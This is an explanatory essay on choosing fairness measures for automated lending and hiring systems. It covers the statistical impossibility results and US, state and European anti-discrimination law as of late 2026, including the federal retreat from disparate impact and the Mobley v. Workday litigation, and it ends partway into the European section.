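# Setting Fairness Goals for Automated Decision Systems: Anti-Discrimination Law, Equity Policy and Software Design

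## Automated decisions, discrimination and measures of fairness

An automated decision system is software that makes, or materially shapes, a decision about a person. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, lenders to approve and price loans, schools and housing bodies to allocate places, and public agencies to select people for investigation. Discrimination law applies to these decisions as it does to decisions made by people. Legislatures, courts and institutions describe in words what fair treatment requires, and someone then has to build those requirements into software. This is difficult partly because engineers measure fairness with statistics, which the law mostly does not use.

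### Written rules and learned rules

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes software that only applies rules people have written. A benefits agency might use it to apply its eligibility policy, or an employer might use it to reject every applicant who lacks a minimum qualification. Other software works out a rule from past cases. For example, a lender's program might favour applicants who resemble earlier borrowers who repaid.

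In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, settled a case about a written rule. The EEOC (2023) announced that iTutorGroup, which sells English lessons to students in China, would pay $365,000 over a charge that it had programmed its software to reject older applicants, turning away more than 200. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the alleged cut-offs were 55 for women and 60 for men. One applicant, rejected at once, reapplied about a day later with the same details except for a more recent date of birth, and got an interview. The company denied the allegations. Some of the press treated the case as one about artificial intelligence, as in Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023). The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the complaint alleged only that a form asked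 for a date of birth and a program rejected people past a certain age.

A learned system contains no such line. The lender supplies records of past loans, including each borrower's details and whether they repaid, and a program finds the combinations of details that went with repayment. It then gives each new applicant a score, and the lender approves those above a cut-off. Deleting race or sex from the records does not make the result neutral, because other variables, called proxies, carry some of the same information. *Classification*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which at the time of writing were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such signals, which together predict it far more accurately.

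### What the law means by discrimination

Anti-discrimination law covers certain traits, such as race, sex, age and disability, which lawyers call protected characteristics. Disparate treatment is the US term for treating someone worse because of such a characteristic. The rule that the EEOC accused iTutorGroup of using is a clear example. European law has a close equivalent, called direct discrimination.

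Disparate impact is the US term for a neutral practice that disproportionately disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended the effect. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, from the same textbook, describes how a claim worked before the legal changes of 2025 and 2026. The claimant showed a disproportionate difference in selection rates, the employer could offer a business justification, and the claimant could still win by identifying another practice that would have served the employer's aim with less discrimination. The European and Commonwealth counterpart is indirect discrimination, where the defence depends on proportionality. *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for British civil servants (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers. This requirement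 disadvantages applicants of other nationalities, however fluent they are.

Technical papers often treat disparate treatment and disparate impact as statistics, but neither is defined that way in law. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) compared 15 US enforcement actions over algorithms with the research literature. They observe that the literature tends to reduce disparate treatment to the use of a protected variable, and disparate impact to a difference in outcomes. This leaves out the parts of a claim that concern reasons. For example, the law could treat two firms with identical selection rates differently if one had a sound business need and no better alternative and the other had neither, but a calculation based only on the rates could not distinguish between them.

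### Equal treatment and equity

People also disagree about what equality means. Equal treatment, which Leslie and colleagues associate with formal approaches to equality, means applying the same rule to everyone. Equity, which corresponds to what they call substantive approaches, concerns how opportunities and outcomes are distributed and, where necessary, takes people's different starting points into account. A lender committed to equal treatment would use one cut-off for all applicants regardless of group, while one committed to equity might ask why creditworthy people from one group so often miss the cut-off, and then change what counts as evidence of creditworthiness, or even the cut-off itself.

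American legal scholars similarly distinguish between anti-classification, the view that any difference in treatment based on a protected trait is discriminatory, and anti-subordination, the view that law should work to dismantle hierarchies between groups even if that means taking the trait into account. Chien and colleagues argue that machine-learning research has concentrated on anti-classification and neglected anti-subordination.

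One practical argument for equal treatment is that people who disagree about who should get what can often still agree on a fair procedure. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* offers this as one reason the law focuses so closely on process. The objection is that a uniform rule can pass on an inequality it did not create. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the case that gave rise to the disparate impact doctrine, the employer had introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. The Supreme Court observed that unequal schooling could explain the racial gap in scores.

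Approaches to handling bias can also be policy-based, equity-based or both. In a policy-based approach, designers build a system to meet a requirement set by a law, regulation, settlement or institutional rule. In an equity-based approach, they build it to reduce unequal outcomes between groups. An approach can be both because the first term describes the source of the goal and the second describes its content. Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice required the company to stop using traits such as race and gender in its advertisement targeting systems. That requirement is policy-based and calls for equal treatment. An engineer who reworks a credit model to narrow a gap between groups, when no rule requires it, is taking an equity-based approach that is not policy-based.

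Some requirements belong to both anti-discrimination law and equity policy. The Public Sector Equality Duty, part of Britain's Equality Act 2010, binds public bodies and the contractors that carry out public functions for them. As Leslie and colleagues explain, a body that plans to use an AI system must consider beforehand how it may affect people with protected characteristics and monitor its actual effect afterwards. The duty also covers advancing equality of opportunity, so a council that adjusts its software for that purpose is both complying with a statute and pursuing equity. US law has long had similar requirements. Title IX, the 1972 statute on sex discrimination in federally funded education, has led to demands for equity in athletic scholarships, coaching and facilities, and the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations.

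### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender has 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, and group membership is a protected characteristic. For the figures below, we also assume that we know which of the refused applicants would have repaid, although no real lender could know this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay | 360 | 200 |
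| Approved | 300 | 140 |
| Approved, and would repay | 270 | 126 |
| Selection rate | 300/600 = 50% | 140/400 = 35% |
| True positive rate | 270/360 = 75% | 126/200 = 63% |
| False positive rate | 30/240 = 12.5% | 14/200 = 7% |
| Positive predictive value | 270/300 = 90% | 126/140 = 90% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Dividing B's rate by A's gives an impact ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. An applicant is "qualified" if they would repay. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the system approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom it approves. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay.

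Each row of percentages corresponds to a possible definition of fairness. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalised odds requires equal false positive rates as well. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values. The lender meets predictive parity exactly but none of the others. Its approvals are equally reliable in both groups, since nine in ten approved borrowers repay. But creditworthy applicants in group B face a 37% chance of refusal, compared with 25% in group A.

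The meanings of "positive" and "negative" vary between systems. In this example a positive decision is a loan, so a false positive is someone who gets a loan and does not repay it. A system that predicts default or crime usually labels the bad outcome "positive", so a false positive is a person wrongly marked as a risk. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

None of the measures is safe to rely on by itself. The same chapter describes a hypothetical company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but selects carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The carelessly chosen recruits will do worse on average, and the company will have created a bad track record for their group. Measures that depend on who is "qualified" are only as good as the definition of the outcome. In the Federal Reserve credit data analysed in the chapter, for instance, failure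 includes being 90 days late on any one account, which is not the same as never repaying.

Conditional parity requires equal selection rates among people who are alike on stated, legitimate factors, such as income. It can miss discrimination that works through the chosen factors. An employer who wanted to keep a group out could demand more education than the job needs, and comparing only people of equal education would not reveal this. Other definitions concern individuals rather than group averages. Individual fairness requires that people with similar qualifications receive similar results, which depends on an agreed way to measure similarity. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another group.

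### Why the measures cannot all match

It would be convenient if the lender could satisfy every definition at once. A short calculation shows why it generally cannot. Take a group of N applicants, of whom a share p would repay. The system approves TPR × pN people who will repay and FPR × (1 − p)N who will not. Among approved applicants the ratio of non-payers to payers is therefore

(1 − PPV)/PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

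and rearranging gives

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR**

In the example, p (often called the base rate) is 0.6 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The right-hand side is 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.75 = 0.125 for A and 1 × 1/9 × 0.63 = 0.07 for B, as in the table.

Suppose the lender wants the two groups to have the same PPV and the same true positive rate. The last two factors of the equation are then equal for both groups, and only p/(1 − p) differs. It is 1.5 for A and 1 for B, so A's false positive rate must be 1.5 times B's. A better model could lower both rates, but their ratio would still be 1.5.

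The lender might instead relax its cut-off for group B until B's true and false positive rates equal A's. It would then approve 150 of the 200 who would repay and 25 of the 200 who would not. B's PPV would be 150/175, or about 86%, so predictive parity would no longer hold. The selection rates would still differ. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so when both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap in selection is the gap in p multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Here that is 0.10 × 0.625, or 6.25 percentage points. The gap closes only if p is equal across the groups or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the system is no better than chance at distinguishing payers from non-payers. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) derives the same two exceptions differently.

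There are also few exceptions for PPV and the two error measures. One is that the groups have the same base rate. Another is that the system approves nobody who would fail to repay, so PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. Perfect prediction is the extreme form of this. The third is a useless system that approves no one who would repay.

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers on educational and employment tests proposed rival definitions of fairness and showed that the definitions conflict. The modern argument began in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity. *Fair prediction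 with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both could be right. It derived the identity above, with reoffending as the "positive" outcome, and applied it to 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. In those data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differ, an imperfect tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates at the same cut-off.

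Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, so that, for example, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive in each group. The second is that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. They can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, whether by a panel of loan officers or by a computer.

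Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) extend this result in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They show that when base rates are unequal, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy more than one of the three main families of criteria: equal distribution of scores, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same in each group. The last family is stricter than predictive parity because it covers refusals as well as approvals. With a good enough model, the lender could approve 200 people from group B, 180 of whom would repay, matching A on both selection rate and PPV. But then 10% of those it refused in B would have repaid, against 30% in A. They also prove that no finite checklist can certify fairness, even when base rates are equal. Each criterion compares the groups on one quantity, and groups that differ at all can agree on every quantity checked and still differ on another.

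Base rates can change, which partly eases the conflict between fairness measures. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who adjust their conduct to the system that judges them. An institution can then set the stakes, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, so that both groups come to behave alike, and equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold. This may require the same decision to carry different consequences for different groups. A lender would have to set loan terms by group, which is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment. Equalising base rates only in the data is no substitute. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites Sariola and colleagues, who found that when hiring data had been resampled to equalise base rates, the usual measures showed parity but a check against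 audit-study data still found a disparity of about 10%.

The choice of fairness measure can matter a good deal in credit, though how much depends on the data. *Classification* compares several lending strategies using 2003 Federal Reserve figures on 174,047 people, assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. When the lender set the most profitable cut-offs, creditworthy Asian applicants were twice as likely to be approved as creditworthy Black applicants. When it equalised approval rates instead, the false positive rate for Black applicants was more than three times that for Asian applicants. Using a single cut-off earned more than equalising error rates, which earned more than equalising approval rates. The fairness constraints may reduce profit less than these results suggest, since the analysis could only move cut-offs and not retrain the score.

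### Who chooses

A decision system generally cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once, and the mathematics does not determine which to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they make no recommendation, and Chouldechova insists that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. One sensible approach is to consider how each kind of error affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. For a clinical score that a physician interprets, it gives priority to calibration. Lending is less clear-cut, because a wrong refusal may deprive someone of a home or a business, while a wrong approval costs the lender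 money and may leave the borrower in default. Penn and Patty point out that the statistical criteria do not specify whose errors matter or how much harm they do.

That judgement may fall to a legislature, a regulator, a court or the lender's board, but it may also fall to an engineer who accepts a software package's default measure without knowing there was a choice. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) note that many researchers have studied when automated decisions are fair, but far fewer have studied why the people who control the systems are entitled to make them. The same gap exists one step earlier, in the choice of a fairness measure. If the lender cannot satisfy group A, group B and its own financial interests at the same time, we need to ask who should decide which of them gives way, and by what authority.

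## Finding the legal standard in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and Congress amended it in 1991 to set out how a claimant proves disparate impact. Those provisions are still in force, but since April 2025 federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law and have withdrawn, or proposed to withdraw, many of the rules based on it. Private claimants and states can still bring cases, so a designer has to look beyond agency policy to the statutes.

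### The three steps under Title VII

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department legal opinion for the EEOC, lays out the steps of a disparate-impact claim before criticizing how the EEOC applies them. First, the claimant must show that a particular practice of the employer causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it does, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

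At each step, the party named has to persuade the court, not merely offer evidence. This matters most at the second step. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required employers only to produce evidence of a business justification, leaving claimants to prove that the justification was inadequate. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in 1991.

Suppose an employer uses software to score résumés and sends its recruiters only the applicants who score above a cut-off. Of the applicants, 300 of 600 men and 120 of 400 women pass. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.6. The software gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment history.

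In the first step, a rejected woman must do more than show that the employer has few female staff. *Wards Cove* concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were not white and most workers in other jobs were. The Court held that this imbalance was not enough, because the claimants had to identify the hiring practices that produced it. The rejected woman must likewise show that the score caused the gap, rather than the recruiters' interviews or a licence that the job requires. If the employer used a written rule, such as rejecting anyone who has been out of work for a year, she could count the people it turned away, but a learned model may combine hundreds of variables. Title VII lets a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if she shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis, so she might challenge the score itself. The employer could reply that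 its supplier can rerun the model without any given variable, and it is arguable whether the elements of such a model are inseparable in the statute's sense.

At the second step, the employer must show that the score is related to the job. The usual evidence is a validation study, which might test whether people with higher scores went on to perform better. Showing that the software predicts whom recruiters used to hire would be weaker evidence, since those recruiters may have chosen badly.

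Suppose a retrained version that ignores employment gaps predicts performance just as well. The shortlist still has 420 people, 264 men and 156 women, but the selection rates are now 44% and 39%, and the impact ratio is 0.89. If the applicant proves this and the employer refuses to switch, she wins, even though the original score was job-related. If no such version exists, the employer may lawfully keep its validated score despite the impact ratio of 0.6, because no step of the legal test requires equal selection rates.

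Age claims follow a different test. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but the 1991 amendments do not cover the ADEA. An employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if the claimant can point to a less harmful alternative.

### The federal retreat

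President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. The order makes it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted by the federal housing department, HUD, 2026). Its rationale is that the law guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes, and that disparate impact creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The order directed agencies to review their regulations. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), it also led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact from their civil rights enforcement.

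A president cannot repeal a statute, so the effect of each later step has depended on whether the disparate-impact standard came from a statute or a regulation. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes, does not mention disparate impact. Agencies had added it by regulation, and the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations. When the Justice Department rescinded its own Title VI provisions on 10 December 2025, claimants therefore had no statutory disparate-impact standard to use instead. The Education Department did the same in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the health department has issued a similar final rule (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).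 A school that uses software to flag pupils for discipline now faces a federal test of intent under Title VI.

Housing is different because the Supreme Court has ruled on the statute, holding in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. A 2013 HUD regulation set out the burdens of proof. HUD narrowed it in 2020, but a court suspended the narrower version before it took effect, and HUD restored the original in 2023. On 14 January 2026 HUD proposed to delete the regulation and leave the matter to the courts. It noted that since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and it maintained that deletion would change nobody's rights or obligations. That is largely right as a matter of law, since the 2015 ruling would stand, but claimants would lose a settled statement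 of what each side must prove. Comments closed on 13 February, and in mid-2026 the National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for borrowers, still described the deletion as a proposal.

The change in credit goes further. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), had recognised an "effects test" since 1977. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule, effective 21 July, stating that the act provides no such test. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that the new official commentary still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A lender whose model relies on proxies without that intent would not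 break the rule. The CFPB also weakened the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special purpose credit programmes, which direct loans to disadvantaged groups.

The CFPB's main argument is that the Fair Housing Act contains language about the effects of a practice and ECOA does not, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports. NCLC answers that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits in terms much like those the Supreme Court interpreted in *Griggs*, that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed the effects test, and that Congress amended the act repeatedly without removing it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the effects test applies to ECOA. *Inclusive Communities* supports the CFPB's approach in that the Court looked for statutory text that refers to the consequences of actions,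 but the Court also gave weight to Congress's acceptance of earlier rulings, which favors NCLC's position.

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the federal court in Washington in May 2026 to overturn the rule. It argues that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the agency gave the public only 32 days to comment and responded inadequately to over 60,000 comments, and that the acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The suit was still pending when NCLC wrote about it, shortly before the rule took effect. Even if the Alliance wins, ECOA protects creditors who relied in good faith on an official rule that a court later strikes down.

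### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

Title VII was harder for the administration to narrow because the statute itself includes disparate impact. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The Office replied on 9 June that they were not.

The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that an employer that fears liability for a racial disparity may try to remove it by taking race into account. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, and the Office concludes that the government may not pressure private employers into doing so either. It considers the pressure pervasive because nearly every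 job requirement disadvantages one protected group more than another.

The Office reads the 1991 provisions as treating disparate impact only as a way of detecting intentional discrimination that an employer has hidden. It does not conclude that the provisions are void. It applies constitutional avoidance, the principle that a statute open to two readings should be given the one that raises no serious constitutional problem. To support its reading, the Office cites *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that section 2 of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

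This leads to three corrections, one for each step of a claim:

- **Business necessity.** The employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumptively job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary practices can create liability.
- **Causation.** From the first complaint onwards, the claimant must show that the specific practice caused the disparity, as opposed to outside factors or the employer's other practices.
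- **Alternatives.** The claimant must prove that another practice would cause less disparity and work equally well, taking account of cost and other burdens. If cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, that is not enough to override the employer's judgement.

The employer with the résumé software would have a much easier case under these rules. It could argue, without producing a study, that steady employment plausibly indicates reliability. The applicant would have to prove that the retrained model was as accurate and as cheap to run, and she might lose if experts reasonably disagreed. It is hard to think of a machine-learned hiring tool that would fail such a test, since almost any tool that predicts something relevant to the job is plausibly connected to it.

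The opinion also condemns the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule and treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The Office counts 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with job performance, and 19 for one showing that a test samples the work itself. In its view, the Guidelines demand far more than Title VII does and wrongly make the employer trace the cause of a disparity.

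In October 2026 the EEOC acted on part of this advice. Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported that the agency had withdrawn a 2012 document on screening applicants with criminal histories. The agency also sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July it had already moved to end the annual reports that large employers file on the make-up of their workforces. Employers should not treat the Guidelines as repealed until a final rule takes effect.

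### The case for keeping disparate impact

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She writes that the lasting question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. This is a serious problem for a test based on intent, because a model trained on past hiring decisions can disadvantage older workers or women without anyone involved wanting that result. Consumer advocates made a similar objection to the CFPB's rule.

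The text and history of Title VII also count against parts of the Office's reading. In *Griggs* the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make the employer's tests lawful. The Office acknowledges the lower courts' finding but argues that the facts, including the timing of the tests, still showed a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Its treatment of business necessity is the most doubtful part. Congress declared in 1991 that it was restoring the concept as it stood before *Wards Cove*, and even that employer-friendly decision held that an insubstantial justification was not enough. "Convenient" is also a weak reading of "necessity".

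The other two corrections have more support. The statute requires plaintiffs to show that a particular practice causes the disparity, and in *Inclusive Communities* the Court called for a robust causality requirement to keep defendants from adopting quotas. On alternatives, the 1991 act refers courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The Office relies partly on *Wards Cove* for its rule about cost, although four justices had said something similar a year earlier.

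Much of the remaining disagreement is about how employers respond to pressure from disparate-impact law. The Office reads *Ricci* as proof that this pressure drives them to discriminate. But the fire department lost that case because the Court held that the department lacked a strong basis for expecting liability, so existing law already restrains the response that the Office fears. The Office answers that the department felt the pressure anyway. The Office's argument is mainly about race, for which the Constitution sets its strictest test, and the Office expressly leaves age claims aside.

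Executive agencies normally follow the Office's opinions, but they do not bind courts. Lawyers and economists told Bloomberg Government that the opinion cannot protect an employer from private suits or state enforcement, and some expect it to be a step toward asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. A rejected applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can sue even if the agency does nothing. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, said that courts are unlikely to hear cases about today's decisions before the president's term ends. An employer that stops testing its software now may have to defend it without test data under another administration.

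### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched private case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in California in 2023. He alleged that employers using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

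Workday is not the employer, so the parties first disputed whether Title VII and similar laws apply to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when it screens applicants. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

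On 16 May 2025 the judge preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Certification at this stage required meeting only a low legal standard, and it let the claimants notify other applicants, who could then choose to join. Workday had told the court that its system rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. That figure counts applications rather than people, and AI features did not necessarily score all of them.

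Workday next argued that the ADEA lets employees, but not applicants, claim disparate impact. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have taken that view, but Judge Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026. She followed a 2017 ruling from her own district and found the EEOC's longstanding interpretation persuasive, though not binding (HR Dive, 2026). Heather Bussing, an employment lawyer, thought the press had made too much of the order. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, she sums up its effect as "not much, carry on". The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates, but it matters to anyone who builds screening tools because most of the people these tools reject are applicants. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately, so the disagreement between courts remains.

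A further ruling on 22 June 2026 extended the case under state law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that California's employment statute can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that statute, Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. The judge also allowed a claim that the software treats medical leave and similar patterns as signs of ill health. She dismissed a race claim by an Asian American applicant because the claimants had not obtained permission to add it.

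The case also shows how hard the first step can be to prove. Law360's timeline of the litigation, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, recorded a ruling in early June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. The claimants must therefore build their own statistics. On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the two filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those who joined. It also argues that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data handed over did not include it, and would not give an opinion on causation.

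Workday also says that claimants were rejected or got no reply both from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail at any employer, so individual accounts of rejection are weak evidence of whether a feature changed the rates. If rejection rates by age were the same in both groups of employers, that would be good evidence that the features were not the cause. The court has not yet ruled on whether anyone suffered discrimination, and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

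### How states set the goal

State law matters more as federal enforcement shrinks. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) announced that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. Maryland added a discriminatory effects standard to its fair housing law in May, and NCLC notes that New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact can violate state law. The states that have specifically addressed automated systems disagree about what such a system must achieve.

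Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. The employer in our example would have had to show that it managed a foreseeable risk sensibly, and a disparity alone would not have determined whether it had complied. The legislature postponed the act and then, in 2026, replaced it with SB 26-189 before the duty took effect. The new law, which applies from January 2027, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires notice that a system is in use and, after an adverse decision, an explanation and an opportunity for human review. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still determines whether the decision was lawful.

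Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to unlawfully discriminate. Under the Act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce it. The résumé software would probably comply with the Act, but the employer could still face a claim under Title VII or the disparate-impact provisions of Texas's employment code.

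In California, Illinois and New Jersey, the use of an automated decision system can be unlawful because of its effects. California's employment regulations on these systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply existing discrimination law, require employers to keep relevant records for four years, and make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in court. An Illinois amendment in force since 1 January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or to use postcodes as proxies for those groups, and requires employers to give notice that they are using AI. The amendment does not spell out a business-necessity defence, so its strictness is open to argument. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted general disparate-impact rules in December 2025. These cover housing and lending as well as employment and expressly include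 automated tools, but they allow a practice that has a disparate impact if it is justified.

For an employer recruiting in all five states, complying with one state's law does not guarantee complying with another's. The table lists the main federal standards as of early December 2026 and who can enforce them.

| Decision | Governing standard | Federal enforcers | Who else can act |
|---|---|---|---|
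| Hiring: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Title VII bars disparate treatment, and disparate impact under the three-step test | EEOC, and the Justice Department against state and local employers; both have dropped disparate impact | Applicants, after filing an EEOC charge; states under their own laws |
| Hiring: age 40 and over | The ADEA bars disparate treatment and disparate impact, with a defence of reasonable factors other than age; courts disagree about whether applicants can claim disparate impact | EEOC | Applicants, after filing an EEOC charge; states under their own laws |
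| Credit other than home loans | ECOA bars disparate treatment; Regulation B has excluded disparate impact since 21 July 2026 | CFPB, other financial regulators and the Justice Department | Borrowers, who must persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading if they claim disparate impact; states under their own credit laws |
| Housing, including home loans | The Fair Housing Act bars disparate treatment and disparate impact; HUD proposed in January 2026 to delete its regulation on the latter. ECOA also covers home loans | HUD and the Justice Department | Tenants, buyers and borrowers; states under their own housing laws |

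## Finding the legal standard in Europe, the United Kingdom and Canada

Indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, remains unlawful throughout the European Union and the United Kingdom. EU directives set a minimum that each member state's law must meet. Those on race and sex cover goods and services, including loans. The directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work and training, though many countries' own laws go further. Britain passed its Equality Act 2010 while it was still an EU member, and *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) describes EU discrimination law as broadly the same as the UK's. Canada has its own test, which in some respects demands more of the defendant.

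### A neutral practice and a particular disadvantage

A claim of indirect discrimination begins with a provision, criterion or practice that applies to everyone. The claimant must show that it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The defendant can then justify it by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim.

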